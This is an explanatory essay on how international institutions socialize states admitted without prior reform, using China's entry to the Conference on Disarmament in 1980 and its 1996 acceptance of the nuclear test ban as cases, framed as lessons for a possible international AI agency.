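# Socialization of states inside international institutions after low-bar entry

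## What it means for an institution to socialize a state

An international institution is a standing arrangement among states, with members, meetings and rules, such as a disarmament conference or a regional security forum. Its founders must decide how to treat states that do not yet behave as the members would like. They can require reform before admission, which political scientists call conditionality. Or they can practise low-bar entry, admitting a state without proof that it already meets the standards and hoping that membership changes it.

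Political scientists call the hoped-for change socialization, and governments have based policy on it. The Clinton administration defended its engagement with China largely in these terms. Defense Secretary William Perry said in 1995 that the aim was to get China to act like a "responsible world power". In his 2003 chapter *Socialization in International Institutions*, Alastair Iain Johnston pointed out that nobody knew how often such attempts fail, because scholars had barely tried to define the effect, let alone measure it.

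Governments that wanted an international agency for AI would face the same decision about whether to admit states with weak safeguards. Much of the evidence comes from older institutions, above all those that China joined in the 1980s and 1990s. Cases of low-bar entry are especially useful because when an institution admits only states that already meet its standard (screening), its members will behave better than outsiders even if membership has no effect.

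### The definition

Sociologists used the word "socialization" long before students of diplomacy did, mostly about children, recruits and immigrants. Johnston follows them in defining it as a process in which social interaction leads newcomers to adopt a group's ways of thinking and acting. Fully socialized newcomers have internalized the group's values, and they explain their actions by saying they are right, where before they would have named a benefit. Johnston expects most real cases to fall short of this to varying degrees.

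The process should work best on a novice, a state or official new to a field and with few settled views on it. Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, gives the example of Petro Chaliy, who headed the citizenship department in Ukraine's presidential administration through the mid-1990s. Chaliy had been an academic researcher on constitutional law and local self-government. Moscow had made the major decisions in Soviet times, so independent Ukraine had few experienced officials, and people like Chaliy had to settle the first principles of citizenship with little to guide them. Western officials and experts changed some minds in Ukraine.

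The example also shows that socialization first changes the diplomats, analysts and policy specialists who attend meetings on a state's behalf. For the state itself to be socialized, those officials must then win arguments at home. Johnston acknowledges knowing much less about this second step than about the first.

Checkel thinks it matters why a state's behavior improves. A state that complies for a reward will recalculate when the reward changes, whereas one that has internalized the rule should comply more steadily. Checkel presents this as intuitively obvious. That is reasonable, but it is an expectation about durability and would need its own evidence.

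### Mimicking, social influence and persuasion

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, a book on China's conduct in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000, separates three processes.

Mimicking means copying other members' procedures and language to cope with an unfamiliar setting, before working out the costs and benefits. Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, recounts that after China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a multilateral negotiating body, its diplomats copied other delegations' routines for drafting working papers and their technical style of argument. Johnston regards mimicking as only loosely a kind of socialization, because it is more a way to survive in a social setting than an effect of the people in it. Still, repetition may turn copied behavior into a real habit, and copied behavior sets precedents that a status-conscious government is reluctant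 to break.

Social influence means conforming to gain approval or avoid disapproval, without a change of conviction. The state must identify at least a little with the audience whose approval is at stake. In the nuclear test ban negotiations between 1994 and 1996, Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would spare their country condemnation and keep its image as a responsible power. Scholars often combine this process with persuasion under the term "normative pressure". Johnston objects because a shamed government and a convinced one act for different reasons.

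Persuasion is a change of conviction through argument, without threats or payments. Checkel studied it closely in the Council of Europe, the human-rights organization based in Strasbourg. In the early 1990s the Council set up two expert committees, one on national minorities and one on nationality. The war in Bosnia politicized the first almost at once. Positions hardened, and its members traded concessions for five years. The nationality committee had a duller subject and spent much of its early time on ways to streamline immigration procedures. In a small working group, people began to argue freely about what nationality should mean, and in at least two cases individuals appeared to rethink their views fundamentally. Checkel bases this on five rounds of interviews over five years, checked against confidential meeting summaries. These are few cases for so much observation, and Checkel readily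 acknowledges that this kind of persuasion is uncommon.

Johnston draws on social psychology to describe three ways an argument can change someone's mind. Listeners may weigh the content and connect it with other things they believe, which takes time, repetition and a good deal of new information. They may instead go by the source, and accept more from people who are liked, familiar or expert. Their own traits also matter; for example, someone who has publicly committed to a position finds it uncomfortable to drop it later. Persuasion doesn't guarantee a peaceful result, because people can also persuade one another that they are rivals.

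Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, lists strategic calculation, role playing and what he calls normative suasion as mechanisms that can promote socialization. By including calculation, he differs from Johnston, who tries to isolate social effects from material ones.

### A change of preferences, in numbers

Preferences are how a state or official ranks outcomes, as distinct from the strategy chosen to reach them. Much of the economic theory of institutions assumes that states leave a meeting with the same preferences they had when they entered, and that only their strategies change. To say that persuasion works is to say that preferences can change too.

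Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon, and each must choose between restraint and cheating. The table shows how one of them values each outcome under two different rankings.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Cheating | Restraint | 4 | 3 |
| Cheating | Cheating | 1 | 1 |
| Restraint | Cheating | 0 | 0 |

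Under the first ranking, the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets one point more by cheating than by holding back, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. Both states therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Trust does not remove the advantage of cheating. If *p* is the probability that the partner will hold back, a state's expected score is 3*p* if it holds back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 if it cheats.

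Swapping the 3 and the 4 represents a state that values mutual restraint above getting away with cheating. Game theorists call the result a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is now worth 4*p* and cheating is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than one half. Once each side thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back, neither expects to gain by cheating, and the agreement is stable without outside enforcement.

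Both states have to change their preferences. If only one does, the other still cheats, and the state that changed, knowing this, cheats as well. A state that has changed is also no better off if nobody believes it has.

Johnston argues that a forum with no power to punish anyone may be adequate if officials who arrive with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma can acquire those of a stag hunt by talking to their counterparts. The usual advice is to fit the institution to the problem, with monitoring and penalties for a prisoner's dilemma and only reassurance for a stag hunt. Johnston is arguing against George Downs and colleagues, who doubt that preferences change this way and would start with committed states and let others in gradually.

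### Other reasons a state might behave better

The same arithmetic shows how little can be read from conduct alone, since several different causes produce the same switch from cheating to restraint.

Material incentives are the simplest way for an institution to change a state's behavior. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than one point for cheating makes restraint the better choice. The state still ranks the original outcomes the same way, so its restraint ends if the penalty is removed. In practice, material and social motives are hard to separate. Ambrosetti criticizes Johnston on this point, arguing that a good reputation helps political leaders obtain material resources, and that powerful states may be pressuring others behind the scenes when a whole conference seems to disapprove.

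Conduct can also change because power shifts between domestic groups. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) uses trade as an example. Before a country joins, groups that benefit from the status quo, such as firms that compete with imports, dominate its politics. Joining gives the groups that would gain from compliance a reason to organize, and policy changes even though nobody has changed their mind. *Locating the Proper Authorities*, edited by Daniel Drezner, adds that domestic actors often deliberately use an international institution to get around opponents at home. Both this explanation and Johnston's can be true. A few diplomats may come back persuaded, then use the institution's language and prestige to prevail over colleagues who were not.

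A state may change its conduct because it has new information, not because it has been socialized. Johnston calls this the most serious objection to his reading of China's record. A state might have had stag hunt preferences from the start but mistrusted everyone. If it puts the probability *p* that others will cooperate at 0.3, restraint is worth 1.2 and cheating 1.6, so it cheats. Some years of harmless meetings raise *p* to 0.7. Restraint is then worth 2.8 and cheating 2.4, so the state's conduct reverses although its ranking of outcomes has not changed. Johnston answers that information has to be interpreted. People believe more of what they hear from those they regard as their own kind, and friends haggling over a price offer more and ask for less than strangers do. An official who saw the world as a prisoner's dilemma should also have grown more alarmed as an institution became more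 intrusive, but some of the Chinese officials he studied grew less alarmed.

The first half of that answer is not enough to prove his point. If friendship makes officials more willing to believe reassuring news, that is a social effect, but it acts on *p* and may not change preferences. If membership only supplies reassurance, low-bar entry will help with states that already preferred mutual restraint and were afraid of being cheated, but it will do nothing for a state that would still rather cheat a trusting partner.

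A state might also pretend to be socialized, repeating the members' phrases to gain the benefits of membership while holding back. Johnston proposes a test. A deceiver should resist more as the institution's agenda begins to touch its core interests, so if a state grows more comfortable as the agenda grows more intrusive, that counts against deception. Calculating behavior alone does not prove deception, however. Johnston later argued, in *Conclusions and Extensions* (2005), that deeply socialized officials may act more strategically than others precisely because they are true believers. That seems right about people, but it makes his thesis harder to refute, because tactical behavior then fits both sincere and deceptive states.

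### Four tests for persuasion

To show that persuasion was at work, Johnston would have a researcher establish four things:

1. The social setting inside the institution was one in which persuasion could plausibly happen.
2. After exposure to that setting, the newcomer's attitudes or arguments for taking part changed, and moved toward those that prevailed there.
3. Its behavior then changed in ways consistent with the earlier change of attitude.
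4. Material payments and threats were absent, and played no part in the decision to conform.

The order of the second and third tests matters. If conduct changes first and the arguments change later, the arguments may be only a justification. The fourth test addresses material incentives directly. A government that has merely been reassured by new information would still pass all four, because it will also change its arguments first and its conduct afterwards, without any material incentive. Johnston therefore has to answer the objection about new information separately.

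The second test is the hardest to apply because attitudes are not visible. Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews for his book, with Chinese officials and foreign practitioners, but Ambrosetti still finds his argument weakest where it relies on official speeches and media coverage. Checkel asked committee members to rank four descriptions of the interactions around them (coercion, bargaining, persuasion and imitation) and asked whether their ranking had changed over the years. He admits that this does not reveal what participants actually think, but it allows him to compare their accounts. He criticizes scholars who infer changed preferences from public statements.

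Passing the tests would show that persuasion occurred. Johnston treats whether it mattered as a separate question, since a ministry may contain a few sincere converts whom the generals ignore.

### Design, and the problem of size

Some settings favor persuasion more than others. Johnston adapts a scheme from the study of domestic institutions and describes any institution along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What favors persuasion | Why |
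|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Small and exclusive to large and inclusive | Small | Members get to know and like one another |
| Standing of members | Equal or unequal authority | One or two members whom the rest regard as authorities | Listeners give weight to an expert source |
| Decision rule | Unanimity, consensus, majority or supermajority | Consensus | Members have to deliberate |
| Mandate | To inform, deliberate, negotiate or legislate | Deliberation | With no benefits to divide, officials feel less pressure to defend a national position |
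| Officials' autonomy | Low to high | High, as on narrow technical issues | Officials whose capitals pay little attention can change their minds |

Low-bar entry relies on the condition in the first row but also weakens it, because every state that enters makes the group larger and probably more varied. Johnston calls the 22-member ASEAN Regional Forum, the open Asia-Pacific security dialogue in which he looked for persuasion, "relatively small", but 22 is a lot of members for a theory based on small, intimate groups.

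Only the group holding the discussion has to be small, so an institution could admit almost every state and still do its serious talking in small groups. The people who changed their minds in Checkel's study sat in a working group of one committee of a pan-European organization. The subject would have to stay technical, since the same organization's committee on minorities made no progress.

An institution could also rely on social influence, which may not need a small group. Johnston (2001) wrote in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* that socialization theories raise questions about accepted notions of the best group size for collective action. In his account of social influence, governments care about accumulating marks of status, and more members can confer more of them. This suggests that a larger audience could help, though that is an inference from his account.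 Similarly, larger majorities produce more conformity among individuals, but each additional person adds less than the one before, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Situational Determinants Of Conformity*.

That finding concerns the size of the majority that agrees, not the institution's total membership. If an institution grows by admitting states that share the newcomer's bad habits, it adds members who will not disapprove of those habits. A state that conforms to win approval does not change its convictions, so its conformity should last only as long as it cares what the other members think.

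Scholars disagree about whether speaking to a large public audience can also change what politicians believe. Checkel reports that Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied the spread of human-rights norms, think it can. In their account, politicians who use the language of rights in public find it hard to back away from what they said, and eventually come to believe it. Checkel finds that persuasion happens mostly in small private meetings, and does not see why politicians who are held to their public statements would come to believe them.

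### Two senses of "laggard"

Johnston calls China a laggard, meaning that it had joined fewer institutions than other powers. In AI, the word could mean that a state is behind in capability, with few advanced chips and no leading models, or that it is behind in safeguards. Here, an AI laggard is a state whose AI safety rules or practice fall short of the proposed entry standard, whatever its technical capability. A country with some of the world's best laboratories but no binding safety rules is therefore a laggard.

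Only some laggards are novices. One government may have weak safeguards because no ministry has yet studied the issue, and its officials could be as open to argument as Chaliy was. Another may have considered the usual rules and rejected them, perhaps from fear of falling behind a rival. Johnston reads the psychology as showing that persuasion is less likely when an attitude belongs to a larger set of mutually supporting beliefs, particularly beliefs about enemies. Two states with equally weak safeguards could therefore respond very differently to early admission.

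## China joins the Conference on Disarmament, 1980

The Conference on Disarmament negotiates arms control treaties in Geneva. When China took its seat in February 1980, the body had forty member states and was called the Committee on Disarmament. China had spent years attacking such negotiations. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, writes that China stood outside the nuclear agreements of the late 1970s and viewed them with some hostility. Beijing believed that the superpowers talked about disarmament while they went on arming, and that the agreements they proposed would preserve their lead.

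### The terms of entry

China did not have to pass a test to join the Committee on Disarmament. It told the UN Secretary-General on 10 December 1979 that it would take part from February. According to the committee's *Final Record of the Fifty-Third Meeting* (1980), the chairman added Chinese to the working languages, and the Mexican, Dutch and Italian delegates welcomed China without asking it to sign a treaty or stop testing first. Members wanted all five nuclear powers to take part, and the chairman doubted that negotiations could succeed otherwise. The chair rotated monthly, and by 27 March China's ambassador, Yu Peiwen, held it and delivered the *Statement made by the Chairman of the Committee on Disarmament* (1980). Since the committee worked by consensus, China could block any decision it disliked, so it gave up very little by joining.

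The institution had also changed in a way that suited China. The United States and the Soviet Union had dominated the leadership of its predecessor, and according to Medeiros, China supported the change because the chair would now rotate.

The members asked for effort and good manners. The Dutch delegate wanted everyone to show restraint in debate and to work on the whole agenda, including items that did not suit their national interests. Hungary, in another record of the Committee on Disarmament (1980), expected "active and constructive" cooperation from China.

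China showed little restraint at first. Vice-Minister Zhang Wenjin devoted much of its opening speech to attacking the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan six weeks earlier. He did not name the country, but the Soviet delegate interrupted him twice. Zhang called for "genuine" rather than "sham" disarmament, by which he meant that the superpowers should cut their arsenals first. He opposed a halt to the production of nuclear weapons because it would freeze the superpowers' lead, and he said that a test ban alone would not reduce anyone's arsenal. But he also asked for a complete ban on chemical weapons, with international inspection.

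### From five officials to a department

China sent fifteen people to that first meeting, more than any other member, although its Foreign Ministry had no arms control division. It soon needed one, because denouncing hegemony could contribute little to the committee's technical discussions. A group of seismic experts was already working on ways to detect nuclear tests, and the Dutch wanted specialists to study what a chemical weapons treaty should cover.

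Chinese diplomats coped by mimicking the other delegations' working papers and technical style. They also collected those papers and sent them home, where officials had to read them. Medeiros traces how China then built a disarmament staff. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials, who knew international organizations in general but not arms control, and posted small teams to Geneva and New York. In 1983 it created a special ambassador for disarmament, which gave China's representative the same standing as other countries' representatives. The first, Qian Jiadong, had no arms control experience, but he had been secretary to the former premier Zhou Enlai, and senior leaders trusted him.

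The ministry had to go to other agencies for technical knowledge. The defence industry's information centre formed a working group of three to five people in 1983 and started rotating its staff through Geneva. Military intelligence had begun sending officers about a year earlier, at first mostly to learn the subject. More than twenty had served there by 2002. One retired diplomat told Medeiros that the first trip to Geneva was also a first introduction to the army and defence industry officials who worked on the same questions.

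Coordination in Beijing grew out of preparing for these meetings and was occasional in the early 1980s. In October 1986, more than fifty scholars and experts met at the seaside resort of Beidaihe for China's first large arms control conference, mainly to discuss the Reagan administration's missile defence plan and the superpower arms race. The Foreign Ministry later began calling together thirty or forty experts when something new came up abroad, and by the early 1990s a smaller group of senior specialists was meeting every month or two.

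In autumn 1997 the ministry turned its disarmament division, which by then had fifteen diplomats, into a department of about forty. Gill and Medeiros (2000) point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that the government was cutting staff elsewhere at the time. The division had become too small for its workload, and a department's director-general carries more weight in arguments with other agencies.

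Medeiros ranks participation in Geneva and at the UN far ahead of other causes of this growth. American institutions also helped. Stanford University alone hosted more than twenty Chinese specialists, and several of the early ones went home to found research programs. The ranking is most convincing for the first few years, because the division, the overseas teams and the ambassador all appeared within about three years of entry, before most of the American exchanges began. By 1997 China had joined several treaties that needed their own staff, so it is harder to say how much of the growth by then was due to the conference.

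### A stake in staying

Each new post gave an official a career that depended on China's continuing to take part, and so a reason to want China to stay, whether or not they believed in disarmament. Sha Zukang, for example, joined the disarmament division in the 1980s, became ambassador to the conference and then headed the new department. According to Ambrosetti's summary of Johnston's argument, the negotiations grew faster and more complicated, and the ministry's experts used their knowledge of the talks to take the lead in coordinating policy among agencies.

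The diplomats came into conflict with the army and the weapons laboratories, because the army and laboratories would have to live with any limits on tests and weapons, while the diplomats had to answer for a refusal. The two sides fought hardest over the test ban in the mid-1990s, but they had already clashed over arms sales. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. Gill and Medeiros give two accounts of the Foreign Ministry's role. In one it opposed the sale and was overruled, and in the other it supported the sale but asked for changes and did not get them.

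Participation also trained people who looked after weapons programs, so the division between diplomats and soldiers was not clear. Pan Zhenqiang, a military scholar who served on the Geneva delegation in 1982, took the subject back to the National Defence University and argued that it mattered to the army. Some of the new expertise was used to get around limits. From 1991 a network of aerospace exporters published a journal that studied missile export rules, and Medeiros thinks much of this work aimed to find out how to keep selling as much as possible.

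### How Johnston studied it

Johnston chose China for *Social States* partly because it looked like a hard case. Its leaders had a strong tradition of realpolitik, the view that states must rely on their own power, and the country might one day rival the United States. But it was also an easy case in one way, because its officials were new to arms control. Evidence that membership changed China would therefore not show that it can change a state whose officials are equally suspicious but more experienced.

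Johnston's book uses the Geneva conference to study mimicking. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson 2012) dates his anonymous interviews to between 1996 and 2001. By then China had been a member for at least sixteen years, and some of the people best placed to remember its entry had presumably made their careers in arms control. They would be good witnesses to how the delegation learned to write a working paper, but their memories of what they had believed in 1980 are less reliable.

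Johnston's numerical indicators of participation include the share of arms control treaties open to China that it had joined. A share is better than a count, which can rise simply because there are more treaties to sign. Ambrosetti reports that, by these indicators, China's old skepticism faded until it was about as active as the other major nuclear powers.

Measuring the share of treaties a state has joined gives every treaty the same weight. A state that joined eight out of ten would score 80 percent even if those eight required it to give up nothing. Gill and Medeiros note that the agreements China joined on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica put no real limit on its nuclear arsenal. They identify the 1996 test ban as the first multilateral agreement with verification that capped China's own weapons.

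### Learning or adaptation

Johnston's 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation* asked which of the two explained this change. A government adapts when it finds better ways to pursue the same goals in new circumstances, and learns when it changes its goals or the beliefs about the world behind them. Either would produce better working papers and a calmer tone, so the positions China took are a better guide to which occurred. The table compares Zhang's speech with what China did or said later.

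| Issue | China's position in February 1980 | Later position or action |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cuts | The superpowers must make drastic cuts first | Much the same in 2024 |
| Promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Wanted an international convention | Still wanted a legal instrument in 2025 |
| Chemical weapons | Wanted a complete ban with international inspection | Ratified a ban in 1997 |
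| Nuclear tests | A ban alone would not bring disarmament | Signed a ban in 1996 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Unfair to ask all states without them to give up the right to acquire them | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 |

China's position on the first two issues has hardly changed in over four decades. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in 2024 that the countries with the largest arsenals should continue making "drastic and substantive reductions", and in 2025 it backed negotiations on the second issue in the conference. Counting treaties can overstate change, since joining the chemical weapons ban raised China's score even though China had asked for such a ban at its first meeting. The last two rows show real reversals, but these came more than a decade after China joined, when it was also under other pressures.

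If anything, China's terms for joining nuclear reductions became harder to meet. In the early 1980s it said it would consider taking part once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988, according to Gill and Medeiros, it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts and no longer gave a figure. This looks like adaptation, since after eight years among professional negotiators China had a more flexible excuse for staying out.

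Other evidence suggests that expertise mostly improved China's bargaining. Medeiros credits the new specialists with making officials better at explaining Chinese policy and defending Chinese interests. Around 2000, China was using its position in the conference to create diplomatic difficulties for the United States over its missile defence plans, and the agenda stalled. Medeiros thought at the time that China's commitment to arms control was slowly weakening. Tudoroiu (2024), in *China as Socializee*, finds a similar pattern across several institutions, including this one. China learned its role and responded to social influence, but it adopted only some of the norms and then tried to change others to its own advantage.

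Domestic events could explain part of the change. Deng Xiaoping had begun his economic reforms about a year before China joined, and Tudoroiu argues that the leadership embraced international institutions to make those reforms succeed. The same policy may well have made Chinese diplomats less ideological everywhere. But it does not explain why the ministry set up a disarmament division in 1982, or why Chinese working papers came to resemble those of other delegations. Reform probably accounts for China's entry and some of the new tone, and membership for the skills and offices that followed.

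A lower sense of threat is a weaker explanation. China felt threatened when it joined, and Zhang predicted that the 1980s would be a decade of crises and turmoil. Better relations with Moscow could have softened China's language later in the decade. But Medeiros writes that in the 1990s Chinese leaders began to worry that the United States wanted to contain them, and the arms control staff still kept growing.

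Mimicking does not show what China preferred, because a state that would still rather cheat finds good working papers as useful as one that would not. Johnston therefore claims only that mimicking in Geneva helped create a group of officials with a reason to keep China in the conference. Such a group can change policy by giving leaders different advice, even if no one who was there in 1980 has changed their mind.

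China has at least kept participating. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025) still supported the conference as the single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. That support required little of China, since the conference's working groups could not agree on substantive reports that year. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) describes a more assertive China that pursued its own interests at the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

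The ministry's specialists did not have to win an argument in Beijing over a multilateral treaty limiting China's own nuclear weapons until the test ban talks opened in 1994, fourteen years after China joined the Conference.

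## China accepts a nuclear test ban and landmine limits, 1994–1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated it from January 1994 to August 1996, and China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature. China had far less testing experience than the United States or Russia, so it gave up more than they did. Johnston treats the decision as a leading example of social influence, meaning conformity for the sake of approval.

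### Opening demands

On 5 October 1993, before talks on a test ban treaty began, China promised to help conclude one "no later than 1996", according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University. China also tested a nuclear bomb that day, so the promise was presumably meant to soften the reaction.

China's delegates in Geneva made several demands that would have weakened or delayed the ban. The demand that caused the most trouble was an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for jobs such as digging canals. Outsiders cannot reliably tell such a blast from a weapons test, so a state could have used the exemption to keep learning about bombs. China also wanted the treaty to protect peaceful nuclear energy and to include a promise it had sought since 1980, that nuclear powers would not use nuclear weapons against states without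 them.

China accepted that the test ban treaty needed a worldwide network of sensors and a right to inspect suspicious sites. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, attributes China's objections about verification to its weaker intelligence capabilities. The United States has its own satellites and other means of watching test sites, and could use them to demand inspections in China, while China and most other countries would depend on the shared network. Gill and Medeiros see a further motive, since an exemption for peaceful explosions would have left the army a way to continue testing, and long arguments about inspections gave the laboratories more time.

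### Testing during the talks

The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and France had paused. China's laboratories were evidently in a hurry, carrying out two tests a year in 1994, 1995 and 1996. Gill and Medeiros calculate that China would have carried out about three tests in the 25 months from June 1994 at its average rate since 1964, instead of the six it did. By their own figures, China had tested at almost the same rate between 1975 and 1978, so the pace was not quite as exceptional as they suggest. But China had never before tested twice a year for three years running, or tested in July or August, as it now did.

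The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) explains that China wanted to finish designing smaller, lighter warheads before a ban made further tests impossible. A lighter warhead lets a missile fly farther, and if warheads are small enough, one missile can carry several.

In May 1995, other governments agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, largely because the nuclear powers had promised to work on disarmament measures such as the test ban. China conducted another nuclear test a few days later. Japan suspended its grant aid in protest and in August froze government grants for the rest of the year. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site at Lop Nur, lodged formal complaints, and protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. President Jiang Zemin replied that China understood their environmental worries but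 that there was no evidence of harm.

France drew some of the anger over nuclear testing when it resumed its own tests in September 1995. Some analysts think China cancelled a test that autumn to calm its neighbors and protect its aid from Japan. In December, China voted against a UN resolution urging a halt to testing, so it was willing to accept considerable disapproval while it still had tests to carry out. After France finished in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and it tested twice more that year.

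### Why a ban was costly

China carried out 45 nuclear tests, while the United States carried out more than a thousand and was also funding an expensive program to keep its warheads reliable without explosions. Under a ban, each country would have to rely on what it had already learned, and China had learned much less. China had earlier objected that a halt in weapons production would freeze the superpowers' lead, and the same objection applied to a halt in testing.

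China kept a small arsenal and relied on being able to hit back after an attack. Its weapons scientists feared that if the United States built effective missile defenses, a small number of older warheads might no longer be enough, and that without tests the laboratories would struggle to develop better ones. They argued that China was not technically ready to sign a test ban treaty, though they did not oppose one in principle.

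### The concessions of 1996

When the negotiators returned in January 1996, the draft had about 1,200 bracketed passages, each marking a dispute. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, gradually reduced their number. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how Ramaker moved China's proposals on peaceful explosions, nuclear energy, security promises and other agreements into four bracketed articles at the end of an outline on 28 March. This respected China's right to defend the proposals while showing that hardly anyone wanted them in the treaty. Ramaker issued a clean draft on 28 May.

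China gave way soon afterwards. In early June it announced that it would stop testing after one more explosion, whereas it had previously said only that it would stop once the treaty took effect. It also dropped its demand for an exemption. China conducted its last test on 29 July, the day the conference resumed, and began its moratorium the next day.

| Issue | What China wanted | What it got | Date in 1996 |
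|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | An exemption | A ban, which a review conference may reconsider after ten years | Early June |
| Its own tests | Freedom to test until the treaty took effect | A moratorium after one more test | Announced in early June, in force from 30 July |
| Entry into force | Accession by every state able to test | A list of 44 states that must all ratify, including India, Pakistan and Israel | 28 June |
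| Approval of inspections | Two-thirds of a 51-member council | At least 30 votes | Between 29 July and 14 August |

China bargained hard over the last item. The United States wanted a simple majority, or 26 of 51 votes, and two-thirds would have been 34. China settled for 30 because it had counted the likely members of the council and thought the United States and its allies could not reach that number on their own. The United States had insisted that the text was closed, but accepted the change to secure China's signature.

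India was furious. It had asked for a commitment to nuclear disarmament and for a different rule on entry into force, and other delegations had told it that negotiations were over. India blocked the treaty in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The delegations pressing China were therefore also willing to make concessions to win its agreement, but they refused to do the same for India.

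China had joined Britain and Russia in insisting that a long list of states ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India had already said on 20 June that it would not sign, so China could expect a long wait before the treaty bound it in full. China still stopped testing at once, without waiting for India, so the moratorium constrained it immediately even if, as a skeptic could argue, its signature committed it to little.

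### The argument in Beijing

The Foreign Ministry wanted to sign the test ban, while the army and weapons laboratories did not, but both sides were divided. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions was "unreasonable". Zou Yunhua, a military officer who served on the Geneva delegation, had written two years earlier that a ban was inevitable.

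According to the officials whom Gill and Medeiros interviewed, the ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. Sha Zukang, who led the delegation in Geneva, was especially active in making this case to the generals. The ministry also argued that signing would give Chinese diplomats more room to maneuver, keep the region peaceful enough for economic growth, and encourage the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals. The leadership sided with the ministry and rejected the military's advice to continue testing. When it announced the moratorium, it included a long tribute to the scientists, workers and soldiers who had built the bomb, apparently to console the side that had lost the argument.

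China's leaders had probably accepted a test ban in principle by 1993, since Chinese officials said from the outset that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. The later dispute may have been mostly about how many tests China could conduct before the ban and whether it could keep a loophole.

### Image and its rivals

Johnston argues that China signed because it did not want to be the state that wrecked a treaty almost everyone else supported. It cared about the opinion of the other nuclear powers, whose status it shared, and of the developing countries for which it claimed to speak. The timing fits this argument, since China made its main concessions after France had stopped testing and Ramaker's draft had left China's demands with little support. In July the government said its moratorium was partly a response to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

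That statement is weak evidence by itself, because any government would rather credit the appeals of friends than admit to pressure from Washington or Tokyo. The ministry's internal arguments are better evidence, since they had to win the agreement of generals who had something to lose. But the ministry presented a good image as a means to diplomatic freedom and economic growth, and Gill and Medeiros find that the decision rested on the national interest, with little sign of a more cooperative outlook. This supports social influence over persuasion as the explanation, but leaves open whether China would have wanted the approval without other benefits.

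China may instead have stopped because its laboratories had finished the tests they needed. Bellamy reported in *The Independent* in 1995 that Western specialists expected China to accept a ban the following year and saw its tests as a last chance to prove smaller warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, write that the tests of the 1990s helped develop the warhead that China's DF-31 family of long-range missiles now carries. NIPP, an American think tank, reads Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) as evidence that Chinese designs were already well advanced by 1992. China may also have gained confidence from American designs, if its spies obtained as much as a US congressional committee alleged in 1999.

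The completion of the test series explains the date of China's last test well, but it doesn't easily explain the promise of October 1993. China set its deadline before it began the six tests, so the laboratories were probably working to the diplomats' timetable. The best evidence would be a record of how many more tests the laboratories asked for and what they expected to learn. Without that record, historians have to rely on the advice of the military, which reportedly wanted to keep testing. That advice is evidence against the idea that China had finished the tests it needed, although weapons designers can nearly always find a reason for another test.

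American help may also have persuaded China to sign the test ban. In *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (The Japan Times, 1999), a commentator recalled a *New York Times* report that Defense Secretary William Perry had offered China technology for simulating tests by computer in 1994, in exchange for its signature. The report does not establish that China received the technology, and an actual deal should have left traces, such as transfers of equipment or Chinese complaints about delay. Olson notes that Johnston acknowledges side payments in some of his cases but considers them unimportant to socialization. Johnston dismisses them too quickly, because if China had received a simulation program, it would have lost much less by giving up tests, and its decision would be much weaker evidence that it cared about its image.

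The effect of Japanese aid is easier to check. China tested three more times after Japan first suspended its grants, so the freeze did not stop the program. But most Japanese aid came as cheap loans, and after the test of July 1996 Japan considered stopping those too. Japan took no action, China signed the test ban, and by the end of the year the two governments were negotiating a package of about $5.3 billion. The loans may have made it easier for China to sign, so this is not the case without material incentives that Johnston would want.

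China's wish to repair relations after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from Johnston's, because it was partly a wish for a better image. Gill and Medeiros place the treaty within a wider diplomatic campaign to end China's isolation, which also included joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. If China mainly wanted foreign investment and normal relations with Washington, it should have cared most about Western opinion and become less careful once relations had recovered. If it wanted respect from a wider audience, it should have continued to worry about the opinion of developing countries. Its public statements suggest the second motive, but it would have made similar statements in either case.

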